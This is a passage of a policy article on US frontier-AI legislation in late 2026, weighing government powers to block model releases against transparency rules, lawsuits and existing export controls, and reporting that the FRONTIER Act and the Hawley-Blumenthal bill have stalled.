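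Supporters of a wider mandate argue, with good reason, that an office that enforces employment law cannot examine an unreleased model, and by the time it can, employers may already be using the model to reject applicants. But testers could share their results with that office without gaining a new ground for blocking a release. Requiring a body that can block releases to protect "healthy labour markets" as well would cause trouble, because almost every useful model replaces somebody's work and officials would have to choose which jobs to protect.

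### The case for no gate

Others think the government should not be able to block models at all. Ball, the former Trump adviser, drafted a statute in 2025 that relies on public safety plans and ordinary lawsuits and includes a three-year national "learning period". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that opposes heavy regulation of technology, wrote in Reason that the choice is between a federal transparency rule and intrusive state regimes with audits, liability and even criminal penalties.

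Transparency rules give officials little to bargain with. Once a company has published its safety plan, it owes the government nothing more, so officials can't delay its next model until it agrees to build a factory. If the model causes harm, victims can sue and use the published plan as evidence.

Testing methods are also immature, which weakens the case for letting evaluators block the deployment of AI models. OpenAI's proposed federal framework would let an evaluator test models but not block their deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that even this framework's main requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. An evaluator that blocked deployment based on such tests would stop some safe models and allow some dangerous ones.

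Lawsuits, however, come only after the harm, and the damages from an attack that killed thousands of people could exceed what any developer could pay. The June letter also showed that the government already has a gate. Without a new law, officials would keep export controls and other existing powers, which come with fewer procedures than either bill. The Institute for Law & AI has said that using old and legally doubtful powers against AI models without due process is a serious problem that needs legislation. People who want no gate therefore have a reason to support an exclusivity clause, but it would have to be broader than the one in the FRONTIER Act and cover national security as well as catastrophe.

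### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these proposals has become law, and Anthropic's draft never became a bill. Stanton reports that federal AI legislation has largely stalled, with Republicans following President Trump's lead in resisting it. The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

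Democrats will then control both chambers. Their leaders have called for AI legislation, but Trump could veto it. On November 30, Amodei published another essay, in which he proposed five principles for AI laws and warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic.
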